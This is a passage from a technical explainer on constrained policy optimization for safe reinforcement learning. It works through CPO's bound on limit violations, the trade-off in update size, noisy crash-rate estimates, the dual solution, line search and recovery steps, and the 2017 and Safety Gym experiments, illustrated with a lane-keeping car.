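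Under those conditions, the two-state car would learn to close in and keep braking. The example goes wrong because one change affects both states and B has no weight in the old data. A neural network trained on recorded trips has both problems.

*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) constrains the value estimates and leaves the size of the policy change unrestricted. Its method, Reliable Policy Iteration, starts from estimates low enough to be safe. In the two-state example, −100 everywhere would be low enough, since a reward of −10 at every step adds up to −100. Each round then raises the estimates as far as it can without letting any of them exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows.

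The value estimates provably never decrease and never exceed the true values, even when a neural network or another approximation represents them. The policy may still get worse from one round to the next, but its true value never falls below the current estimate. For safety, a lower bound that never decreases is arguably more useful than a guarantee of improvement that nobody can check. The proof requires the condition to hold exactly in every state, but the practical version replaces it with a penalty. The method was tested on an inventory problem and classic control tasks such as balancing a pole.

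Eshwar and colleagues also argue that conservative policy iteration and TRPO need accurate values for every state and action. This seems to overstate the requirement for conservative policy iteration, which needs the advantages to be accurate only on average over the states visited.

Döring and colleagues prove that updates like PPO's converge, meaning that over a long run training reaches policies that small changes can hardly improve. Their result does not rule out individual updates that make the policy worse. The proof relies on showing that the error in the surrogate's slope grows at most in proportion to the distance the network's weights have moved since the last data collection. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that action probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and that errors in the advantage estimates are limited.

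Li, Liu and colleagues derived tighter bounds for long sequences of decisions. They work on language models, where each word is an action and the full sequence gets a single score between 0 and 1. For T steps and a KL divergence of at most D in any state, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is T(T − 1)D. With D = 0.0001 and 4,096 steps, this bound is 1,677, which is meaningless when the score cannot exceed 1. Their best bounds for the same case are much smaller, at 8.2 and 4.1 depending on what else is known about the two policies, but are still too large to guarantee anything.

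They consider the classical bound acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps, where it is 0.99. At ten steps a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. For one minute of driving, scored once at the end, the classical bound is 36, and their bound that grows as T^1.5 is about 2.

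## How update size affects the risk of breaking the limit

CPO accepts an update only if the surrogate predicts that the new policy's cost return will not exceed the limit d. The surrogate becomes less accurate as the new policy moves further from the current one, so a policy predicted to just meet the limit may exceed it. The update size δ therefore affects how large a violation one update can cause, as well as how fast the car learns.

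### CPO's bound on the violation

Achiam and colleagues give the worst case in their Proposition 2. If the new policy solves CPO's update problem, then

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

The term added to d is the largest violation the update can cause. In this term, ε_C is the cost counterpart of ε′ in the return bound. It is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage, calculated with the old policy's advantages. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the new policy's action on an icy bend makes a crash 20 percentage points more likely, ε_C is at least about 0.2.

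The proof mirrors the one for the return bound. The true cost return exceeds the surrogate by at most the penalty in Corollary 1, with ε_C in place of ε′, and CPO keeps the surrogate at or below d.

The bound scales with the square root of δ because KL divergence grows as the square of the change in behaviour. To halve the bound, the designer has to cut δ to a quarter of its value.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² grows with the horizon because costs add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and an unusual action can leave the car in unfamiliar states for about that many steps. The factor is 400 when γ is 0.95 and 40,000 when γ is 0.995. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that such a bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks to match. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.995 without loosening the bound would require dividing δ by about 11,000.

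Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, write the same bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they multiply every return by 1 − γ, which turns it into an average per step. This makes the bound look tighter, but the limit shrinks by the same factor.

Under Proposition 2, violations do not build up across updates, because CPO measures the cost return again at each update and targets the same limit d. This holds only while some policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit. Otherwise, CPO takes a recovery step, and the corresponding result from Tangri and Calliess guarantees only that the cost return will not rise by more than the same amount above its current value.

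### What the bound is worth in numbers

| γ | δ | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 17.0 ε_C |
| 0.95 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 ε_C |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 5,630 ε_C |
| 0.995 | 0.0001 | 563 ε_C |

Achiam and colleagues used the settings in the third row for all their experiments, with limits between 0.1 and 10. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) used the settings in the fourth row on several of the same tasks.

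In one of these tasks, a simulated point robot collects apples and avoids eight bombs. Each bomb it hits adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.1. The cost return can't exceed 8 even if the robot hits every bomb, so the bound at δ = 0.01 is informative only if ε_C is below 0.0014.

The lane-keeping car, with a cost of 100 per departure and a limit of 1, is a similar case. If the trip ends at the first departure, the cost return cannot exceed 100, so with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001 the bound is informative only if ε_C is below 5.8. ε_C exceeds 5.8 if the new policy's action makes a departure six percentage points more likely in even one state.

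For the bound to guarantee a violation below 0.1 when ε_C is 1 and γ is 0.95, δ would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. One update could then shift the mean angle of a steering policy with σ = 0.1 radians by only about 0.0015 degrees in every state, compared with about 0.25 degrees at δ = 0.001.

Realistic crash rates require a far smaller δ. At 50 km/h and ten steps a second, one crash per million kilometres is one crash in 720 million steps. With a cost of 1 per crash and γ = 0.95, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping the worst-case violation no larger than the limit, again with ε_C = 1, would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

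Measured violations are much smaller than the bound. In the two simplest tasks of Achiam and colleagues, the cost return followed the limit almost exactly, and in the others CPO respected it approximately. Results were less favourable in the later *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which tested CPO on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. CPO's final cost was 33.3 for a car pressing buttons among hazards, 28.1 for a hopping robot and 26.9 for a point robot steering towards a goal, but below 20 for an ant-like robot and a humanoid. The largest of these violations is about a third of the limit, while the bound for CPO's original settings is hundreds of times the limit when ε_C is 1.

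Proposition 2 is useful because it shows that smaller updates, shorter horizons and milder worst cases all reduce the possible violation, and by how much. It cannot be used to certify that a car is safe, because the possible violation is far larger than the limit at any practical update size, and because ε_C, like ε′, may depend on a state that never appears in the data.

### When the violation shrinks faster than √δ

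Proposition 2 leaves ε_C as it is, but a smaller update can reduce ε_C too. As in the proof of TRPO's theorem, a new policy that behaves almost like the old one in a state has an expected advantage close to zero there. If the KL divergence is at most δ in every state, then ε_C is at most √(2δ) A_max, where A_max is the largest cost advantage of any single action, ignoring the sign. Putting this into Proposition 2 gives

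violation ≤ 2δγA_max/(1 − γ)².

This bound is proportional to δ, so quartering δ quarters the bound. At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001, it is 0.76 A_max. To guarantee a violation below 0.1 with A_max = 1, δ must be at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 3,800 times the maximum under Proposition 2 with ε_C = 1. Achiam and colleagues note that earlier bounds, including TRPO's, contain this second factor of divergence.

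CPO limits only the average divergence. With δ = 0.001, an update could shift the steering by a quarter of a degree on every step, or by 8 degrees on one step in 1,000 and not at all on the rest.

Suppose the two-state car from the previous section incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it chooses to stay too close, and the limit is zero. The old policy never stays too close, so it has no cost. As before, one update shifts probability α to the riskier action in both states, and the other shifts α in state A but changes the policy in state B completely. The surrogate predicts a cost return of zero for both updates, so both pass CPO's test.

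| α | Violation if both states change by α | Violation if B changes completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.000009 | 0.089 |

When both states change by α, the violation is 9α², so reducing α tenfold reduces the violation a hundredfold. When B changes completely, the same reduction in α reduces the violation only about ninefold, nearly in proportion to α. For policies that start out random, KL divergence grows roughly as α², so the violation shrinks roughly as δ in the first case and as √δ in the second.

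Neural networks usually change smoothly, which makes the faster pattern plausible for small updates. Belouadah and colleagues explain that if the slope of the cost changes by at most L per unit of movement in the network's weights, a straight-line prediction of the cost is wrong by at most L/2 times the squared length of the step. With L = 50 and a slope of 10, a step of length 0.1 changes the predicted cost by up to 1, with an error of up to 0.25. A step of length 0.01 changes it by up to 0.1, with an error of up to 0.0025.

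*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) builds its trust region on this idea. It limits the squared distance the weights can move instead of the KL divergence, so it does not rely on an average over visited states. However, weight changes of the same size can affect behaviour much more in one part of the network than in another, and L is unknown for a driving policy.

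### An update that never breaks the limit

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep every policy within the limit, at least in theory. It replaces the trust region with penalties for moving away from the old policy. With D as the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old, the new policy must satisfy

surrogate cost return + [√2 γε_C/(1 − γ)²] √D ≤ d.

The left-hand side is never below the true cost return, so any policy that passes this test meets the limit. A similar penalty on the surrogate return ensures that the return never falls.

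This update always has at least one solution if the old policy meets the limit, because the old policy has a divergence of zero from itself and so passes the test. If the old policy is over the limit, there may be no solution. A newly initialised network steers more or less at random, so a designer would first have to obtain a safe policy some other way.

Achiam and colleagues warn that the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1, so the steps might be small. A short calculation shows that they can disappear altogether. The algorithm needs a value for ε_C before it knows which policy it will choose. Without a limit on the change in every state, the only value certain to be large enough is A_max. With that value, the following holds for any new policy:

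- The surrogate cost return can fall by at most √2 A_max√D/(1 − γ).
- The penalty rises by √2 γA_max√D/(1 − γ)², which is γ/(1 − γ) times as much.

The ratio γ/(1 − γ) is 19 at γ = 0.95 and 199 at γ = 0.995. Any policy change therefore adds more in penalty than it can remove in predicted cost. A policy at the limit cannot be changed, and no permitted update can bring a policy above the limit back within it. The penalty also always outweighs the predicted gain in return, so training would never change the initial policy.

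Learning progresses only if the penalty shrinks faster than the predicted gain as updates get smaller, which happens when the divergence is small in every state. CPO drops the penalties to allow steps large enough to learn from, but this leaves the risk of breaking the limit described in Proposition 2.

### Overshooting and learning too slowly

Large updates risk overshooting the limit, but small ones need more driving. Suppose the policy must change its mean steering angle by 5 degrees to learn a manoeuvre, and the standard deviation of its steering angle is σ = 0.1 radians. If each update uses 50,000 steps of data, as in three of CPO's original tasks, it takes 83 minutes of driving at ten steps a second.

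| δ | Largest shift per update | Updates needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26° | 20 | 28 hours |
| 0.00001 | 0.026° | 195 | 11 days |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0015° | 3,300 | 190 days |

These figures assume that every update shifts the angle by the same amount in every state and always in the right direction, so real training would usually take longer.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off for a related method. It proves that, with a small enough trust region, the policy can return to the safe region even after two bad updates in a row. To guarantee recovery from more bad updates, the trust region must shrink faster than the number of bad updates grows, and a smaller trust region needs more training steps and samples. According to the paper, a guarantee for one or two bad updates is enough for mild errors.

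Small updates can also increase the total harm if the starting policy is unsafe. If a policy's cost return begins 8 above the limit and each update lowers it by 2, the car drives with violations of 8, 6, 4 and 2 before it meets the limit, for a total of 20. If δ is 100 times smaller, each update lowers the cost return by about 0.2. The policy then needs 40 updates to meet the limit, and the violations add up to 164.

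A small δ is therefore safer for a policy near the limit, while a larger one may be safer for a policy well above it. A fixed δ is a compromise between the two. For a real car, it is better to start from a policy that already meets the limit, because small updates then only make training slower.

### What one batch can miss

Proposition 2 assumes that the algorithm knows the old policy's cost return and cost advantages exactly. Tangri and Calliess note that neither CPO's bounds nor their own account for errors in estimating these quantities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that calculating the expected cost exactly would require averaging infinitely many trips, so in practice it is always an estimate.

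Cost estimates can be very poor when crashes are rare. Suppose the policy crashes on 1% of trips and the limit is 0.5%. A batch of 100 trips then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no crash. If the only cost is 1 per crash, every cost in such a batch is zero. The policy appears to be well within the limit, and the batch contains no evidence about which actions lead to crashes. Unless the cost estimates retain information from earlier batches, CPO then makes the same update as TRPO, which has no cost constraint.

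Reducing δ limits the harm from each uninformed update, although it does not make the crash rate easier to measure. When the cost constraint has no effect, the predicted cost return can rise by up to √(2δ) A_max/(1 − γ), which is 0.89 A_max at γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001. This bound is proportional to √δ even if the policy changes by the same small amount in every state, so the faster scaling from the two-state car no longer applies. Smaller updates also allow more batches, and so more chances to observe a crash, before the policy has moved far.

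Collecting data from more trips makes the estimated crash rate more accurate. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of an estimated event rate is roughly proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the probability of the event and N is the number of trips. Measuring a 1% crash rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 trips per update, and measuring a rate of one in 10,000 with the same relative precision takes about a million.

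This may partly explain why CPO did so well in the apple-and-bomb task. Each batch held about 3,300 short episodes, so a policy at the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode would hit about 330 bombs per batch. A car that crashes once in 1,000 trips would crash about three times in 3,300 trips.

Several experiments confirm that noisy cost estimates do harm:

- *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* cut the data for each update to 1% of the usual amount, or 500 steps. Reward and cost both fluctuated more, for CPO as well as for the paper's own method.
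- Milosevic and colleagues added random noise to the cost value estimates of their own trust-region method on a simulated ant-like robot. The total violation over training increased with the amount of noise. They also report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, partly because its cost advantage estimates are noisy.
- Tangri and Calliess trained CPO to keep the share of trips that exceed a cost threshold at or below 2%. On three simulated tasks the share settled at 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Of 30 runs per task, none met the target on the first two tasks and two did on the third.

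One remedy is to lower the limit in proportion to the uncertainty. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) derives a bound on the error in a batch's cost estimate and lowers the limit accordingly, so that the true limit holds with a chosen probability.

### Experiments that vary the update size

There is little direct evidence on how δ affects violations. Achiam and colleagues used a single value throughout, so their results cannot show its effect.

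*A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (2022) reports a test of CPO at three step sizes, with five runs per setting. In the simulated task, a point robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Step size | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 75.2 ± 7.1 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 0.00003 | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 19.2 ± 1.9 |
| 0.00001 | 83.2 ± 6.8 | 17.2 ± 0.1 |

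CPO exceeded the limit at every setting, and its cost was highest at the smallest step size. Under Proposition 2, reducing the step size δ tenfold should cut the worst-case violation to about a third.

This result is consistent with the bound, which only caps the violation and applies only to updates predicted to meet the limit. A policy that stays far above the limit may be taking mostly recovery steps, and smaller recovery steps bring it back more slowly. The differences are also not much larger than the spread between runs. The experiment varied a "clip ratio", which the original CPO does not have, so its step size may not correspond exactly to δ.

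*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* changed CPO's step size indirectly, by switching off the check that normally shortens an update if it fails to meet the cost limit or the trust region. With δ = 0.01 and no check, CPO took larger steps. These made training less stable, with reward varying more, especially for a point robot running in a circle, but they helped CPO find policies within the limit slightly sooner. This fits the trade-off for a policy that starts out unsafe.

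*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) varied the step size of its method, which improves the reward first and then corrects the cost. Performance stayed stable across the settings, and the cost kept fluctuating around the limit. The cost correction may have hidden any effect of step size, so this is weak evidence about CPO. A clearer test would change only δ, start CPO from a policy safely below the limit, use batches large enough to measure the cost accurately, and record any violation after every update.

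## Computing a constrained update

CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those that lie in the trust region and have a surrogate cost return within the limit. A driving policy has thousands of weights or more, and no program can search all their combinations. Achiam and colleagues therefore solve a simplified version of the problem and check the answer against the data. One iteration has four steps:

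1. The car drives with its current policy and records a batch of trips.
2. From the batch, the program estimates how the surrogate return, the surrogate cost return and the KL divergence respond to small changes in the network's weights. It also estimates how far the cost return is from the limit.
3. It calculates the best small change of weights. If no change inside the trust region looks able to meet the limit, it calculates a recovery step instead.
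4. It shortens the change until the new policy passes a set of checks on the batch, then adopts that policy and starts again.

### The simplified problem

Let x be the change in the weights, a list with one number per weight. The batch supplies four quantities:

- The *reward gradient* g is the slope of the surrogate return with respect to each weight.
- The *cost gradient* b is the slope of the surrogate cost return.
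- The *excess* c = J_C − d is positive when the current policy is over the limit and negative when it has room to spare.
- The *curvature matrix* H measures how quickly the average KL divergence grows as the weights move away from their current values.

Close to the current policy both surrogates are nearly straight lines, so a change x alters the return by about gᵀx and the cost return by about bᵀx. (gᵀx means each slope times the change in its weight, added up.) A straight line cannot describe the KL divergence, which is zero at the current policy and has zero slope there. Its first useful term is ½xᵀHx, where H contains its second derivatives. Statisticians call H the Fisher information matrix. The problem is then to

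maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The matrix H is needed because equal changes in two weights can affect the driving very differently. In the earlier steering example, with σ = 0.1 radians and δ = 0.001, a weight that shifts the mean angle one for one has a curvature of 1/0.1² = 100, so it can move by up to 0.0045. A weight with a tenth of that influence has a curvature of 1 and can move ten times as far.

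Multiplying every reward by ten scales g but leaves the best x unchanged. The scale of b matters, however, because the program adds bᵀx to c. If b comes from the average cost advantage per step, it must be divided by 1 − γ to match a discounted cost return.

This approximation is still in use. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the cost constraint but solves the same kind of local problem.

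### Solving for the two directions

The solution depends on H⁻¹g, the direction that raises the return most for a given KL divergence, and H⁻¹b, the direction that raises the cost most. Calculating H⁻¹ is infeasible for a large network. One policy that Schulman and colleagues trained had 33,500 weights, so its H would have had 1.1 billion entries.

The *conjugate gradient* method finds a vector v with Hv = g without constructing H. It starts from a guess, measures the error g − Hv, and corrects the guess along a new direction chosen not to undo earlier corrections. Suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and g = (1, 1). Starting from zero, the first correction gives (0.4, 0.4) and the second gives the exact answer, (0.25, 1).

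Each round needs only one product of H with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten rounds were enough and that more did not speed up learning. Those ten products would still take over 90% of the computing time, so Schulman and colleagues estimated H from a tenth of the batch. H is only used to measure distance, and they report that the smaller sample did little harm. CPO has to run the method twice, once for g and once for b. The software library garage also defaults to ten rounds and adds a small regularisation term to the products with H.

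### Two prices instead of thousands of weights

The program can now replace the search over x with a search over two Lagrange multipliers. Here ν is the price of a unit of cost and λ is the price of moving away from the current policy. (Earlier sections used λ for the price of cost.) The penalised objective is

gᵀx − ν(c + bᵀx) − λ(½xᵀHx − δ),

and for fixed prices its maximum is at

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ.

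The vector g − νb is the gradient of the return minus ν times the cost return. A CPO step is therefore a TRPO step on a penalised reward, with ν as the penalty weight.

Define q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. Putting the best x back into the objective leaves an expression in the two prices alone:

(q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ.

The *dual problem* is to minimise the dual function over non-negative multipliers λ and ν. Separate limits on collisions and lane departures would require three multipliers, one for each limit and one for the trust region, however many weights the network has. With a single limit, a formula gives both multipliers.

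The program can first ignore the cost, which means setting ν = 0 and λ = √(q/2δ). If the resulting step meets the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise the best step lands exactly on the limit, and the prices are

λ = √[(q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)] and ν = (r + λc)/s.

These formulas fail when, according to the estimates, no policy in the trust region meets the limit. This happens when c is positive and c²/s is greater than 2δ, because reducing the cost return by c requires a KL divergence of at least c²/(2s).

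### An example with two weights

Suppose the policy has only two weights, with H the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. Raising either weight improves the return, but raising the first also adds to the cost. For example, raising the first might make the car drive faster, and raising the second might make it steer more smoothly. The trust region is a circle of radius √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. The other quantities are q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1.

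With no limit on cost, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which follows the direction of g to the edge of the circle. This step raises the cost return by 0.141.

Now let c = −0.05, so that the cost return may rise by at most 0.05. The multipliers are λ = √(1/0.0375) ≈ 5.16 and ν = 1 − 5.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.74, and the step is (0.05, 0.194). The first weight rises by the full 0.05 that the cost limit allows, and the second rises as far as the trust region then permits. The predicted gain in return falls from 0.283 to 0.244. Since ν ≈ 0.74, raising the cost limit by 0.01 would add about 0.007 to the gain.

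| Excess c | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | −0.159 |
| −0.05 | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.244 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | +0.073 | 0 |
| 0.19 | (−0.19, 0.062) | −0.128 | 0 |
| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 |

A policy slightly over the limit can get back to it and still improve its return. Once the excess is above about 0.14, meeting the limit lowers the predicted return. At c = 0.3, no update in the circle meets the limit, so the program takes the recovery step (−0.2, 0). The bound on lost return in "Why a small enough update cannot make the policy worse" assumes that keeping the old policy is permitted, so for CPO it covers only updates that start within the limit.

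The original paper by Achiam and colleagues uses two conventions for the trust region. The main text bounds ½xᵀHx by δ, as here, while the appendix with the closed-form solution bounds xᵀHx by δ. The test for an unreachable limit is c²/s > 2δ in the first convention and c²/s > δ in the second. With δ = 0.02 and c = 0.17, c²/s is 0.029, so the limit is reachable by the first test and unreachable by the second. A program that combined the main text's bound with the appendix's test would therefore take unnecessary recovery steps. The appendix also minimises where the main text maximises, which reverses the sign of g and therefore of r.

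Such details can change the algorithm's behaviour. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, uses the 2δ test. However, the code in its documentation calculates ν from λc − r, when it should use λc + r because its g points uphill, as it does here. For the example with c = −0.05, that code sets ν to zero and proposes the plain TRPO step. Only the later check on the batch keeps the cost within the limit. It shrinks the step to (0.046, 0.046), which gives a predicted gain of 0.093 instead of the 0.244 from the correct formula.

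The same code takes c from the total cost of an episode but b from the average cost advantage per step, with no conversion between them. In long episodes, this makes any update appear to have almost no effect on the cost, so the program would tend to treat the limit as either irrelevant or impossible to meet. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CPO more structured mathematically than PPO with a learned penalty, but more complex to implement. Benchmark results for CPO may partly depend on the implementation.

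### Checking the proposal on the batch

The proposed step solves the simplified problem, but the real surrogates are curved, so it may not solve the original one. CPO therefore runs a *backtracking line search*. It computes the surrogates and the KL divergence at the new weights without the linear and quadratic approximations, then checks them. If a check fails, CPO shortens the step and tries again.

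Suppose that in the example with c = −0.05 the surrogate cost return actually changes by x₁ + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the changes in the two weights. The proposal (0.05, 0.194) raises it by 0.0875, which exceeds the permitted 0.05. At 80% of the proposal's length, the rise is 0.064, which is still too large. At 64% it is 0.047, so the program accepts this third try, (0.032, 0.124).

OmniSafe shortens the step by a fifth each time and makes up to 20 attempts, the last at about 1.4% of the original length. It requires three things:

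- The average KL divergence must not exceed δ.
- The surrogate cost must not rise by more than the room left under the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the surrogate cost must not rise at all.
- The surrogate return must not fall, unless the policy is over the limit.

If every attempt fails, the policy stays unchanged until the next batch. The constrained method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the same rule.

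The check takes little compute and is worth including. Schulman and colleagues report that without a line search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. But the check reuses the batch that produced the proposed update, so a policy can pass every check and still exceed the limit, for the reasons given under "How update size affects the risk of breaking the limit".

### Recovery steps

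A policy can end up over the limit because an earlier prediction was wrong or because training started there. If the limit is still within reach, the ordinary update brings the policy back, as in the third and fourth rows of the table. Otherwise CPO ignores the return and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

In the example, the recovery step is (−0.2, 0). As c rises towards 0.2, the set of permitted steps shrinks to that single point, so the ordinary update approaches the recovery step continuously. If the slopes stay the same, a policy that starts with an excess of 0.3 takes one recovery step, which reduces the excess to 0.1, and then one ordinary step to the limit. A line search checks recovery steps too.

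Ignoring the return does little harm if recovery is brief. With a limit of zero, however, recovery may never end, as *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small counterexample. In a driving version, a car behind a lorry can stay there or pull out. Once out, it can pass gently and earn a reward, or cut in sharply and sometimes crash. The best policy always pulls out and passes gently, and never crashes.

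A policy that starts random cannot reach this behaviour through recovery steps. Pulling out more often would raise the cost while the car still sometimes cuts in, so no recovery step makes pulling out more likely. The policy always keeps some chance of cutting in, so its cost never reaches zero and the recovery steps continue. If the car pulls out 10% of the time at the start, its return can never exceed a tenth of the best possible.

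Wagner and colleagues also found signs of this when they trained CPO with a cost limit of zero on seven simulated tasks, in which robots avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit. CPO completed 77% to 100% of episodes without cost, but its average return was negative on five of the seven tasks. On a task in which a simulated car circles inside a safe area, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests long periods of recovery.

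SB-TRPO has no separate recovery step. Each update must achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region (75% in the main experiments), and it uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. In the two-weight example with c = 0.3, the best such step is (−0.15, 0.132). Compared with a recovery step, it lowers the predicted loss of return from 0.2 to about 0.02 but leaves an excess of 0.15 instead of 0.1.

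SB-TRPO's average return was positive on all seven tasks. On three of them, however, it completed clearly fewer episodes without cost than CPO did. For example, when a point robot had to steer to a goal among hazards, SB-TRPO completed 68% of episodes without cost and CPO completed 86%. For training on a real road, where each extra update over the limit adds danger, CPO's faster recovery may be worth the lost return. A limit above zero also makes endless recovery less likely, since the policy does not have to eliminate every unsafe action. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* uses a simpler method that adds the reward gradient to the recovery direction.

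### Tightening the cost with a predictor

Because the update rests on so many approximations, Achiam and colleagues build in a safety margin. They replace the cost C with a larger one,

C⁺ = C + Δ,

where Δ is never negative. In their experiments C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network with 32 hidden units learns to estimate this probability from the recorded trips, and the program retrains it at each iteration. T is 5 steps for the simplest robot and 20 for the others.

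Like the graded costs described earlier, the tightened cost starts to rise before harm occurs. But since C⁺ is never below C, a policy that meets the limit on tightened cost return also meets it on true cost return, however poor the predictor is.

The margin can be much larger than it looks. Suppose the predictor is accurate and unsafe events are isolated and last one step each. At each of the T steps before an event, an unsafe state lies within the next T steps, so each event adds T to the total of Δ on average, no matter how early the danger becomes visible. With T = 20 and no discounting, the tightened cost is about 21 times the true cost, so a limit of 0.2 events per episode becomes a limit of about 0.01. The ratio is much smaller for long stays in an unsafe area.

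This may explain why Achiam and colleagues multiplied Δ by 0.01 in a task where a four-legged robot has to avoid bombs, and by 1 in the tasks where robots can stay outside a safe area for many steps. With the smaller weight, the ratio is about 1.2. A designer who sets d from a tolerable crash rate would have to allow for this ratio, or the car would drive much more cautiously than intended.

### Smoothing the cost advantages

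CPO needs advantage estimates for both reward and cost, and both are noisy. Achiam and colleagues calculate them with *generalised advantage estimation*. For each step after an action, the method compares what happened with what the value network predicted, then adds up the differences, giving less weight to later ones. A smoothing parameter between 0 and 1 sets how fast the weights shrink. (Most papers write it as λ, the same symbol as the multiplier, but the two are unrelated.) At 0 the estimate relies almost entirely on the value network, while at 1 it uses every recorded cost until the end of the trip, which avoids the network's errors but is much noisier.

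They used 0.95 for rewards throughout. For costs, the value made no difference for the simplest robot, but the more complex ones needed a value below 1. With a value of 1, the program greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Overestimating the cost gradient makes actions look more harmful, but it is unsafe because it also makes the cost look easier to reduce. In the example with c = 0.3, suppose the program estimates b as (2, 0) when it is really (1, 0). Then c²/s is 0.0225, below 0.04, so the limit appears reachable. The program takes the step (−0.15, 0.132), which it predicts will remove the excess. The true excess afterwards is 0.15, whereas a recovery step would have left 0.1.

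### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with three simulated bodies: a point that slides on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. All the policies were networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so the humanoid's policy had about 9,000 weights.

In the *Circle* task, the robot earns reward for running fast around a circle with a radius of 10 or 15 units. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a straight corridor, 5 or 6 units wide, through the middle of the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the robot inside, much as a lane-departure cost keeps a car in its lane. The *Gather* task uses the apples and bombs described in the previous section. Each apple earns a reward of 10, and the ant loses 10 if it falls over.

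| Task | Limit on cost return | Steps per episode | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |

TRPO ended up over the limit in these tasks, so the highest rewards required unsafe behaviour. CPO stayed close to the limit.

The main alternative to CPO was a primal-dual method, which made the same trust-region updates but adjusted its penalty weight gradually between updates. It usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, then rose sharply before the penalty weight had adjusted. CPO avoids this lag because it calculates ν from scratch at each update. Starting the primal-dual method with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the point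 robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

Most of the published cost curves show the tightened cost C⁺, which CPO was limiting, so when one of these curves is at the limit, the true cost was somewhat below it. Point-Gather is the exception, because its episodes were too short for the predictor to be useful. For the two ant tasks, Achiam and colleagues also plotted the true cost with and without tightening. CPO came close to meeting the limit without tightening, and tightening almost eliminated the remaining errors.

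The 2017 paper also compared CPO with fixed penalties in Ant-Circle, by training TRPO on the reward minus 1, 5 or 50 times the tightened cost. (The paper prints a plus sign, which Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrects to a minus.) With a penalty of 1, the ant incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked, so the experiment does not prove that fixed penalties fail, but it does show how narrow the workable range can be. CPO found a suitable trade-off without a search for the right penalty.

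The success did not carry over to harder tasks. Achiam later ran CPO without the predictor on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, where the layout of hazards changes every episode. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on nearly every task. Its excess cost was on average 59% of what PPO incurred with no limit, and for a four-legged robot it was slightly higher than PPO's.

Achiam attributed the failure to errors in the surrogate, because the surrogate cost had stayed within its limit. The missing safety margin probably contributed too. Sampling noise is another possible cause, since a batch for the simpler robots held only 30 episodes. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because penalty methods with batches of the same size mostly met the limit.

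## Other trust-region methods that enforce a limit

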